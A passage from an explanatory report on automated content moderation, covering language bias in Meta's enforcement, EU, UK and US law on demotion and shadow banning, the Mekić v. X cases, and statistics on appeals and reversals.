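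Macpherson reaches a different conclusion about minorities, writing that where platforms do restrict acceptable speech, the burden falls overwhelmingly on groups such as people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and religious minorities. The digital-rights group EFF noted reports in January 2025 that Meta's mistakes had included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. As with conservatives' claims, these claims need to be checked for whether some groups break the rules more often than others. Sap and colleagues' count of wrongly flagged tweets partly provides that check, but the count came from test classifiers, not a live platform.

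The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, reported a sharp rise in threats and hate speech on Meta's platforms after the company reduced enforcement in January 2025 (Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*). The group's researchers blamed both looser rules and users' greater exposure to political content. Meta announced both changes on the same day, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

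### Arabic and Hebrew enforcement

Unequal enforcement has had some of its most serious consequences in Arabic. In its ruling on the Al Jazeera post, the Oversight Board recommended an independent review of how Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew, and Meta commissioned one from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. BSR's September 2022 report examined moderation during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and that Meta's systems detected potentially violating posts at significantly higher rates in Arabic. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Palestinians therefore lost posts that should have stayed up, while abusive posts in Hebrew were more likely to go undetected.

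BSR found no intentional bias by Meta as a whole, but concluded that its moderation had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to report what was happening to them. This was partly because Meta's policy on dangerous organisations bans praise of groups that US law designates as terrorist, including Hamas, and so was more likely to affect Palestinian posts. BSR also identified errors. Meta sometimes sent posts to Arabic-speaking reviewers who didn't know the Palestinian dialect, and its classifier was probably less accurate in that dialect because it had learned from such reviewers' decisions. A contractor's employee added the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, to a block list. The name also appeared on a US government list as part of an armed group's name.

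The next major dispute was over the threshold at which Meta's system hid comments. Normally the system hid comments that it classified as hostile with at least 80% confidence. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta recorded a surge in hateful comments. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta temporarily lowered the threshold in much of the Middle East, and to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. Meta could do this without changing the wording of its rules or the classifier.

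If the scores were accurate, the change also shows how Meta weighed the two kinds of error. A comment scored 0.80 is four times as likely to be hostile as acceptable, so hiding comments only from that score up makes sense if one wrongly hidden comment is as bad as four hostile comments left up. A comment scored 0.25 is three times as likely to be acceptable as hostile, so the lower threshold makes sense only if one hostile comment left up is as bad as three wrongly hidden. Meta was therefore treating missed abuse as twelve times as serious, relative to wrongful hiding, as it had before. That might be defensible during a war, when a threat can lead to violence, but it was a decision about Palestinians' speech, and the public learned of the new threshold from a newspaper.

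Later complaints show what people experienced, but not how much of it the threshold caused. Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 reports of Facebook and Instagram removing or restricting content about Israel and Palestine in October and November 2023, and judged that 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine. It had asked the public to send in cases, so the ratio can't be used as an error rate. The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, used test accounts and found that Instagram had demoted posts with images of the war and suppressed some pro-Palestinian hashtags. Meta attributed problems of this kind to a bug.

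### Four languages with few moderators

Palestinian Arabic has received a formal review. In 2024 and 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, studied speech that gets less attention: Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It surveyed frequent social media users and interviewed people with direct experience of moderation, such as content creators, moderators and digital-rights advocates. The Maghrebi survey had more than 500 respondents in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia.

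The difficulties varied by language. Companies gave Arabic-speaking moderators posts from across the region, including posts in dialects they didn't understand. For Kiswahili, CDT compared Meta's single set of global rules with TikTok's regional adjustments and with JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform that moderates using local knowledge. Tamil speakers described altering spellings or mixing scripts to keep their posts from disappearing. CDT found little sign that the major platforms could moderate at all in Quechua, a family of Indigenous South American languages with millions of speakers.

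These studies are more useful for explaining errors than for counting them. A moderator knows whether she received posts in a dialect she couldn't follow, so her account is good evidence of how a company assigned its work. A user who believes a platform hid his post may be right, or the post may have been unpopular. Frequent users who answer an online survey also differ from other speakers, and the studies may leave out people who have given up on a platform.

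### What carries over to language models

Most of the Arabic and Hebrew findings, like CDT's, concern human reviewers and older classifiers, and the Facebook studies mainly measured changes to ranking. None of them gives an error rate for Meta's 2026 language-model systems. Some causes of the problems they found may have disappeared, since a company no longer has to find a reviewer who speaks Moroccan Arabic if its model already understands the dialect.

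Other causes could easily persist after the switch, including training on the decisions of reviewers who misunderstood a dialect. Sabadin and colleagues' controlled tests in Arabic and Hindi, and Meta employees' complaints in 2026 about languages other than English, suggest that some problems remain, but neither is an audit of the live system. Thresholds carry over most directly, because a company can still hide comments from one territory at a score of 25% and from another at 80%, whatever model produces the score.

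Outsiders could test part of this without Meta's help. Speakers of Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic could post matched sets of harmless comments from similar accounts, then use other accounts to check which comments had disappeared. That would measure wrongful hiding, but they would also need view counts to measure demotion.

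## What the law requires when a classifier limits reach

European Union law requires a platform that restricts a post to tell the author and give reasons, so authors there shouldn't need test accounts to discover that a platform has hidden their posts. British law gives authors less protection, and American law gives them almost none, partly because US courts have treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own speech.

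### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. It has applied since August 2023 to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and since February 2024 to the rest. Five of its articles matter most to the author of a demoted post.

| Article | What the platform must provide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
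| 15 | A yearly report on its automated moderation, with indicators of accuracy and a possible error rate | Gives general figures, not a check of any one post |
| 17 | A statement of reasons to the author | Applies only if the platform thinks the post is illegal or breaks its terms |
| 20 | A free internal complaint system, open for at least six months after the decision | Staff need only supervise the decisions |
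| 21 | Cooperation with an outside dispute body that the author chooses | The body's decision isn't binding |
| 27 | The main parameters of its ranking system, in plain language | Covers the most significant criteria, not the whole formula |

Article 17 of the DSA helps authors the most. It requires platforms to give them a statement describing the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule the author supposedly broke and the ways to appeal. The statement must also disclose whether software detected the post or made the decision. Clayton Bax of onyxdigital points out that, under the DSA's preamble, restrictions on visibility include demotion in ranking and shadow banning. Because the platform must provide the statement, X can't comply with a tool that leaves authors to look up their own labels.

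The main exception is for deceptive, high-volume commercial content. It should cover most ordinary spam, but probably not a group of people posting the same political slogan in replies, since they aren't selling anything.

A larger gap arises because the duty to explain a restriction may depend on the reason for it. If a platform demotes the council report because a classifier labelled it a violent threat, the platform must give the newspaper an explanation. If the report drops because the platform gives less weight to comments on political posts, as Facebook did from 2021, the company can argue that it needn't explain because it hasn't accused the newspaper of breaking a rule. *The DSA’s first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) notes that the European Commission, the EU's executive, is examining under Article 17 how Meta handled the demotion of political content. Until this is settled,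 a company can reduce its duty to explain by giving a subject less weight instead of prohibiting it.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act will matter more as language models take over review. It requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A system in which one model labels a post and another rejects the appeal, with no person involved, would break that rule. But the article doesn't set a minimum time for human review. A company could have a model draft every decision and an employee approve hundreds an hour, and still argue that it had complied.

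An author who loses can go to a dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform pays the body's fees if the author wins. A decision after 90 days is still useful to someone who has lost an account, but it comes too late for a newspaper whose report was newsworthy for only a day.

Article 27 also gives readers some control. If a platform offers several ways of ranking a feed, readers must be able to switch between them easily, and the largest platforms must offer one that doesn't use profiling. Golunova (2025), *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, reports that in October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had violated the DSA by failing to preserve users' choice of a chronological feed. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom brought the case, which later went to appeal. Readers who choose a chronological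 feed may see a newspaper's posts that the ranked feed would have buried, but the newspaper can't choose the feed for them.

Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy figures in Article 15 by the official languages of the member states. This is close to what the Oversight Board's co-chairs asked Meta to publish. The breakdown should show whether a classifier is less accurate in Maltese than in German. But Article 42 doesn't require platforms to give separate figures for Tamil, Palestinian Arabic or any dialect, or to separate news from other posts.

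None of these articles requires a platform to publish its prompts, thresholds or ranking weights, or to name the base model behind a classifier. Bax adds that the DSA doesn't endorse X's reason for secrecy. The DSA's only exception for security or trade secrets in this area concerns data for researchers, so a platform can't cite worries about "gameability" to avoid giving an author reasons. Under Article 40, regulators, unlike authors, can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms.

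### Mekić v. X

The first court test of these duties began with a post on X. On October 11, 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher and privacy activist with more than 20,000 followers, wrote about an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse images. He quoted a warning that the chats of hundreds of millions of people would be scanned to find relatively few criminals, and linked to an article by the Dutch public broadcaster NOS about criticism of the plan.

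The headline contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system, which looked for certain words, flagged the post's criticism of a policy on child abuse as possible child exploitation, much as the invented classifier labelled a report of a threat as a threat. The system restricted Mekić's whole account. His posts vanished from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him, and X stopped suggesting his name when users began to type it. A modern language model might well have classified the post correctly, but X would still have owed him an explanation if the model had made the same error.

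Mekić learned of the restriction two days later, from other users. X lifted it on October 16 after a further review found it unjustified, but didn't tell him that either. X answered his emails with an automatic reply pointing him to the Help Center. In November it wrote that it had "automated mechanisms" for detecting such material, with safeguards meant to protect journalists and researchers. It didn't identify the post until January 12, 2024, three months after the restriction began. By then he had started two cases, representing himself in both.

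In the small-claims case, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected X's argument that Article 17 covers restrictions on particular posts but not on an account. The judge reasoned that restricting an account also restricts every post on it. The automatic reply contained none of the required information, and the January letter left out both the extent of the restriction and the ways to appeal. X had failed to prove that the November message reached Mekić, and the judge found the message far too general anyway. X also pointed to the enormous number of posts it handles, but the judge answered that the DSA calls for more effort from large platforms.

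The judge declined to issue a formal declaration of this breach, because Mekić now knew the reason for the restriction and hadn't claimed any harm from the missing notice. Mekić did receive $1.87, about six days' worth of his $9.68-a-month Premium subscription. That award was for breach of contract, although Leerssen calls the ruling the first damages award under the DSA. The judge also held that X's terms, which let it withdraw paid services at any time and for any reason, were unfair to consumers. The judge's strongest order, which concerned another article of the DSA, gave X two weeks to provide Mekić with a proper point of contact or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

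The second case relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives people extra rights when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. X argued that its restriction wasn't fully automated because people had designed the system. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, disagreed and held that human involvement counts only when someone with the power to change the decision reviews it using all the relevant information. By that test, a decision would still count as fully automated if an employee approved a language model's classification without reading the post.

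The court also found the effect significant because Mekić used the account professionally and a false association with child abuse could have had serious consequences. X should therefore have told him about the restriction when it imposed it. It also had to explain which factors the system had considered, in enough detail for him to understand and challenge the decision. He had not asked for the algorithm, and the court noted that he had no right to it.

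The court also ordered X to disclose any reputation scores and labels attached to his account, along with his entries in Guano, an internal log of the actions X takes on accounts. X denied using reputation scores or labels, but the court found this unconvincing after seeing screenshots of labelled accounts. It set a penalty of €4,000 for each day X failed to comply.

X handed over the Guano notes with large parts blacked out as trade secrets, and appealed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal checked each deletion against the full notes and rejected most of them on April 14, 2026, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X couldn't explain how showing Mekić the labels on his own account, such as "not suitable for work", would help anyone evade its systems. The court let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because those times might reveal to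 bots how fast its defences react.

The court examined the "gameability" argument more closely here than X has in any statement. A company can keep a detail secret if it can say how someone would misuse that detail, but a general fear of misuse isn't enough. The ruling doesn't extend to prompts, which aren't anyone's personal data. The Dutch government doesn't think the ruling changes the law much. Van Bruggen (2026) told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that the court had applied existing rules to a particular case.

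The two cases show that a determined legal expert can find out why a platform hid his posts, though it took him two and a half years to establish how much of his own record he could see. Few authors could do the same, and many would have less evidence. Leerssen points out that anyone can check whether an account appears in a search, but a lower place in thousands of personalised feeds is much harder to prove. The GDPR also protects people, not companies, so a reporter can ask for the labels on a personal account, but a newspaper can't use this right to see the labels on the newspaper's account.

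Leerssen describes a Belgian case in which Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, won a larger sum, €27,279.03, from Meta for wrongful and undisclosed restrictions on his reach. That ruling also relied on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and the events in the case predate the DSA.

Techdirt argues that the duty to give reasons goes too far because it forces sites to explain themselves to trolls and effectively outlaws shadow banning, which works against malicious users because they don't know about it. That is a real drawback, and the exception for commercial spam removes only part of it. Leerssen, who later co-wrote an expert opinion for the Mekić appeal, accepts that notices are expensive and could help people evade moderation. But he thinks excessive transparency is a remote danger while platforms so often fail to send notices at all. Mekić's experience supports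 him on that point, since X knew within days that it had made a mistake and still said nothing.

### The Commission's proceedings against X

Private lawsuits correct a platform's treatment of one account at a time. For the largest platforms, the European Commission can investigate a whole system and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The fine concerned the design of X's blue checkmarks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data, not demotion or missing statements of reasons.

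The European Commission has not yet decided the parts of the X case that bear on reach. On January 26, 2026, it extended its 2023 investigation into whether X manages the risks of its recommender systems, and opened another into the use of Grok on the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The extension covers X's switch to a Grok-based recommender (Mann, *EC probes Grok, X*, 2026). The Grok investigation mainly concerns sexualised images that the chatbot made of real people.

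Both investigations rest on duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which under the DSA include risks to freedom of expression and media pluralism. The Commission could therefore ask whether X's labels disproportionately affect news or certain languages. It hasn't announced that it is doing so, and X's own reports may not help much. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. Her article, published on December 3, treats the Grok investigation as still open.

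The public has also had trouble seeing such reports. In February 2026 the European Ombudsman (2026) criticised the Commission for refusing to assess whether it could release one of X's reports. The Commission had presumed such reports were confidential, although the DSA requires platforms to publish them eventually.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to open up its advertising records and give researchers access to public data, and gave X six months to carry it out. A board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). If X follows the plan, outsiders should find it easier to do the kinds of audit that restricted data has made difficult.

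X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support the company. The department accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it was enforcing its law objectively and would defend the fine in court.

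### Advance notice for news organisations

An explanation sent with or after a demotion comes too late for most news, so Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, gives news media a chance to respond beforehand. Before a very large platform suspends an outlet's content or restricts its visibility for breaking the platform's terms, it must send the outlet a statement of reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. If the platform goes ahead, it must prioritize any complaint from the outlet.

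Making a platform wait a day before demoting a report can preserve most of its readership. Suppose the council report would normally draw 3,000 readers, 80% of them in the first 24 hours, and a demotion cuts its readership from then on by 90%. If the platform demotes the report as soon as it appears, 300 people read it. If the platform has to wait a day, 2,400 people read it before the demotion and 60 afterwards, even if the editor never replies.

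The rule has wide exceptions, though. It doesn't apply when a platform acts on its duties to deal with illegal content, protect minors or reduce systemic risks. A threat to burn down a town hall is probably illegal, so a platform whose classifier mistakes the newspaper's report for a threat may think it can skip the notice. The exception can therefore depend on the label the newspaper would want to dispute. Article 18 might not have helped Mekić either, even if he had been a registered outlet, because X's system had flagged his post as possible child exploitation.

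To qualify, an outlet must declare that it is editorially independent of governments and political parties, discloses its owners, answers to a regulator or a recognised system of self-regulation, and doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review. The platform then accepts or rejects the declaration. If it has reasonable doubts that the outlet is subject to such oversight, it must ask the regulator or self-regulatory body concerned.

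The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 takes a similar approach, imposing three duties on the largest and riskiest platforms, called Category 1 services.

| Protected content | Who or what qualifies | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|
| News publisher content | Broadcasters with a licence, and publishers that meet tests such as having a standards code, a complaints process and a UK address | Give notice, reasons and a reasonable time to respond before acting |
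| Journalistic content | Anything produced for journalism with a link to the UK, including posts by individuals | Take its importance into account, and offer a fast complaints process |
| Content of democratic importance | News or posts that seem intended to contribute to UK political debate | Take its importance into account, and treat different political opinions alike |

The duty to give notice doesn't apply to content that the platform reasonably considers illegal, so it has the same weakness as the EU rule. It is also less clear about demotion, because the Act's definition of restricting access covers hiding a post temporarily or making readers take an extra step to see it, but doesn't mention ranking it lower in a feed.

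These three duties start later than the rest of the Act because they depend on a register of Category 1 services, which the regulator, Ofcom, had still not published at the end of 2025, and on codes and guidance to follow. The duties on illegal content have been in force since March 2025. They require platforms to accept complaints from any user who thinks automated detection has made their posts less likely to be seen in a way the terms of service don't allow. But platforms don't have to tell users about the demotion, so users may never know they have grounds to complain.

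Critics of both laws object that somebody has to decide who counts as media. In the EU, the platform decides first, so the company whose classifier made the mistake also controls access to the safeguard against it. Involving a government-controlled regulator may not help, because it could vouch for loyal outlets and reject the rest. Critics also fear that propaganda sites will fill in the form and gain a day's protection for every false story.

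Supporters reply that the privilege is modest, because a propaganda site gets a hearing but no right to stay online, and the platform can still act at once against illegal material. Platforms were also sorting media from non-media long before either law existed, and a law at least makes the criteria public. YouTube, for example, favours established outlets in searches about elections, and X's code exempts accounts with high reputation scores from some labels.

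That answers the worry about propaganda better than the worry about small outlets. A lone reporter who covers council meetings in Basque or Tamil may not belong to a press council, and would also fail the UK's test for a news publisher, which requires material by more than one person. The duty on journalistic content was written with such reporters in mind, but it gives them a faster complaints process instead of a warning.

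### The United States and a question about language models

American law starts from the platform's rights. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing posts because of their viewpoint or, in Florida's case, because they came from political candidates or news organisations. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on July 1, 2024, the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they hadn't examined everything the laws might apply to.

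Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also gave those courts guidance. She wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it removes or demotes posts under its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does when choosing what to print. The First Amendment, which limits government control of speech, therefore protects those choices, and a state can't override them just to create a better balance of views. The opinion didn't decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. X's feed uses both kinds of selection. Its visibility filter enforces X's rules and would probably be protected, but protection is less certain for Phoenix, which predicts what each reader will like or reply to.

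Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the opinion but wrote separately about automation. She imagined a platform whose owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove hateful content. She left open whether any human being with constitutional rights has chosen to reject a particular view if a large language model decides what is hateful.

Whether a model's moderation decisions count as the company's own expression may depend on how the company uses the model. If employees write a detailed policy and a model applies it, the company has a fairly strong claim to be expressing its own view, even if the model makes mistakes. If they write only "remove hateful posts", more of the judgement comes from the model. In Pagan and colleagues' simulated feeds, a model instructed only to rank posts still showed consistent preferences that no one had asked for. A platform that rents its model from a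 competitor would have the hardest case, because it would have to claim another company's training choices as its own expression. The evidence that classifiers inherit values from base models could therefore weaken a platform's constitutional defence.

Two later rulings considered whether automated output counts as expression, though neither concerned moderation labels. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida cited Barrett's opinion in a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, and declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That September a federal appeals court refused to block most of a California law on personalised feeds for minors, because whether such a feed is expressive depends on the facts of each case.

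Treating curation as speech can also expose a platform to lawsuits over it. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, decided in August 2024, an appeals court drew on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. Section 230 therefore didn't block a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl to whom the app had recommended a dangerous challenge. Another appeals court took the opposite view of Facebook's algorithm in February 2025. If more courts follow *Anderson*, platforms that claim an editor's rights could find it harder to avoid an editor's liabilities. That would help people harmed by posts a platform promoted, but it wouldn't help authors whose posts were demoted.

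American law gives those authors little to rely on. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, and Section 230 usually defeats lawsuits over removals. Both state laws in *Moody* would have required platforms to explain some decisions to individual users, and Florida's covered shadow banning. The Supreme Court didn't rule out such requirements, but told the lower courts to consider whether the explanations would burden the platforms' own expression too heavily. An American version of Article 17 might therefore survive if the notices took little enough work to produce, and language models reduce that work.

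The federal government has attacked platform "censorship" without creating such a right. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal officials not to help suppress lawful speech. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, then invited complaints from people whom platforms had banned, demonetised or shadow banned. In August its chairman warned technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with European or British law could be illegal. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA. The Justice Department continued this campaign in 2026 by supporting X.

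The DSA gives authors the notice and appeal rights that people who complained to the FTC about shadow bans lacked, even though US officials describe the law as censorship. Officials have a stronger argument about other parts of the law, since a company facing large fines for "systemic risks" may remove lawful posts to be safe. If the FTC tried to make platforms carry particular views, it would face the same constitutional problem that Texas and Florida did.

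### What an author can demand in each place

The table compares what the author of an ordinary demoted post can demand, and what news organisations get in addition.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the demotion | Yes, if the platform thinks the post is illegal or breaks its terms | No general right | No |
| Reasons | Yes, including whether software decided | No general right | No |
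| Complaint to the platform | Yes, with human supervision | Yes, if automated detection seems to have gone beyond the terms | Only if the platform offers it |
| Outside review | Certified dispute bodies and courts | Courts; Ofcom doesn't settle individual disputes | Courts, with little chance of success |
| Access to labels on a personal account | Yes, under the GDPR, with exceptions | Yes, under similar data-protection law | No general federal right |
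| Extra rights for news media | Usually 24 hours to reply beforehand | Notice beforehand, once the Category 1 duties apply | None |

Many other countries have nothing like Article 17. Bax, writing from South Africa, finds no local equivalent to the DSA's rules on reasons, ranking or researchers' access. South Africa's privacy law restricts automated decisions that substantially affect a person, but he thinks a visibility label would almost certainly not have a large enough effect to qualify. He may be too pessimistic, because the Amsterdam court found that a few days of reduced reach could significantly affect a man who used his account for work. A South African court could reason the same way, but nobody would have to tell users that their reach had been limited, so they might not know there was a decision to challenge.

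The DSA protects people according to where they are, whatever language they use. If a classifier wrongly labels a Tigrinya speaker's post about the war in northern Ethiopia as incitement and the platform demotes it, the speaker can demand a statement of reasons under the DSA if they are in Stockholm, but not if they are in Ethiopia.

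## Appeals and audits: what they catch and what they miss

The DSA requires platforms to send a copy of each statement of reasons, without personal details, to a public database. Platforms also publish figures on complaints, and the outside dispute bodies report on their decisions. Outsiders can use these records to get some idea of how often people challenge a restriction and how often they win.

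### The EU's database of restrictions

In September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, filed by 367 platforms. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Most of these statements have nothing to do with speech. Maynard, in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, points out that Google Shopping files the large majority of them, almost all about product listings, so a total across platforms mostly counts that service's decisions.

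Demotions are hard to find in the DSA Transparency Database, whose category for visibility restrictions also includes removals. According to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), 79.3% of social media platforms' early decisions restricted visibility, and on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube the most common such restriction was removal. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) put demotion at about 25% of moderation actions, though X didn't distinguish it from removal. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) found that platforms had filed some limits on reach, such as making a video ineligible for recommendation, under "other".

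The database also disagrees with what platforms report elsewhere. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared it with eight platforms' own transparency reports for the second half of 2025. The table gives each source's count of the times six of these platforms acted on their own initiative to enforce their terms, so the two columns should match.

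| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

X files statements only about illegal content, so the database can't show how often X's spam checks or Grok's ratings reduced anyone's reach. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, yet reported acting on the same day that users posted the content. Trujillo and colleagues call this combination implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their own reports but marked no statements as fully automated.

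Even if the database were complete, nobody could use it to check whether a label was right, because its statements don't identify the posts.

### How often platforms reverse themselves

Complaint figures give a partial answer by showing how often platforms reversed their decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026) reported that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users had appealed since the law took effect. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculated a rate of 39% for the second half of 2025, based on 45.3 million complaints. TikTok reversed 46% of appealed decisions and YouTube 10%.

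Those totals combine demotions with removals, account suspensions and rejected product listings. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June 2025, counts demotions separately. The table gives its results for some categories.

| Reason for demotion | Posts demoted | Complaints | Demotions lifted | Complaints that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 5,635 | 1,390 | 835 | 60% |
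| Hateful conduct | 48,115 | 9,516 | 4,358 | 46% |
| Violent and graphic content | 284,781 | 47,845 | 28,143 | 59% |
| All reasons except fact-checks | 1,223,732 | 219,408 | 123,100 | 56% |
| Fact-checked misinformation | 8,982,386 | 207,579 | 9,303 | 4% |

Software made all but 26 of the 1.2 million demotions, excluding fact-checks. Authors complained about roughly 18% of these demotions, and more than half of those complaints succeeded. The council report would probably have fallen under the violence and incitement category, where 60% of complaints succeeded. The percentages are approximate because some complaints concerned posts that Facebook demoted before January.

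These figures don't necessarily mean Facebook's classifiers are usually wrong, because Facebook demotes posts that may be "problematic, or low quality", and Meta says a demotion doesn't indicate a violation. The figures also leave out posts that lost reach because the feed gave less weight to comments on political content, since Meta didn't list that as a reason for demotion.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

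Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate". It is a poor measure of error because it depends on who appeals and who reviews the appeals, as well as on how many mistakes the platform makes.

Suppose a platform demotes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them by mistake. Authors appeal 20% of the mistaken demotions and 2% of the correct ones, and reviewers judge every appeal correctly. Each of the other rows changes one of these assumptions.

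| | Appeals against mistakes | Appeals against correct decisions | Decisions reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2,000 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 53% |
| More rule-breakers appeal | 2,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 | 18% |
| Reviewers miss half of the mistakes | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 26% |

The error rate is 10% in every row. YouTube's low reversal rate could therefore mean that its first decisions were accurate, that many appeals were hopeless, or that its reviewers were reluctant to overrule the system. YouTube reported 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which fits the explanation that many appeals were hopeless but could also mean that YouTube is too quick to punish people for appealing.

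Differences in how often people appeal can also distort comparisons between languages. For each official EU language, Meta reports the percentage of automatically restricted Facebook posts that it later restored. The rate was 24.7% for Maltese, 18.5% for German, 10.7% for English and 5.9% for Slovenian. The classifiers may be less accurate in Maltese, but equally accurate classifiers could produce much the same gap if Slovenian speakers appealed a quarter as often as Maltese speakers. Meta warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

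### What outside bodies decide

An outside body can correct a platform that judges its own decisions too leniently, but only if the platform sends it the post. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that platforms rarely do. The centre handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but not X. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes and decided 10,285.

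| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform sent nothing to review | 7,378 | 72% |
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

When the centre could review the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. The rate was 52% for posts a platform had removed and 63% for reported posts it had left up. Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes.

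Platforms often lost cases by default because they didn't respond, which inflates their apparent failure rate. If defaults count as losses, platforms lost 88% of the centre's cases. Maynard reports a similar figure, 85.5%, for all outside bodies in the second half of 2025, and wonders whether stronger cases reach these bodies or platforms' own reviews are too generous. Defaults are a simpler explanation for much of the difference between outside and internal reviews.

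A win may also change nothing, because the rulings aren't binding. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues examined results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok's handling of the disputed content ended up matching the body's decisions in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's in about 13%. Two of the five authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth, but they still describe its results as uneven.

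Few people take disputes with platforms to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to issue a decision. It began accepting disputes about demotions only in March 2026, the last month its report covers, so it has not yet published separate results for them.

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram don't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

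### How many mistakes appeals correct

In the earlier example of a million posts, the classifier wrongly flagged 19,800 acceptable ones. Suppose the platform demotes them all and tells 10% of the authors. If 5% of those authors appeal and 60% of them win, the number of corrected posts is:

19,800 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 59

The platform corrects 0.3% of its mistakes, even though most of the authors who appealed won.

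| Change | Authors told | Of those, appeal | Of those, win | Posts corrected | Share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 60% | 59 | 0.3% |
| Every appeal succeeds | 10% | 5% | 100% | 99 | 0.5% |
| Five times as many authors appeal | 10% | 25% | 60% | 297 | 1.5% |
| The platform tells every author | 100% | 5% | 60% | 594 | 3.0% |
| It tells every author, and 18% appeal | 100% | 18% | 60% | 2,138 | 10.8% |

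Doubling any one of the rates doubles the number of corrections, so the potential gain from each depends on how far it can rise. Perfect reviewers would correct only 40 more posts, while notifying every author would correct 535 more. A platform can send these notices with software, and doing so on this scale is feasible. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* reports that in early 2024, users received a notice for over 81% of the Facebook posts whose removal qualified for one.

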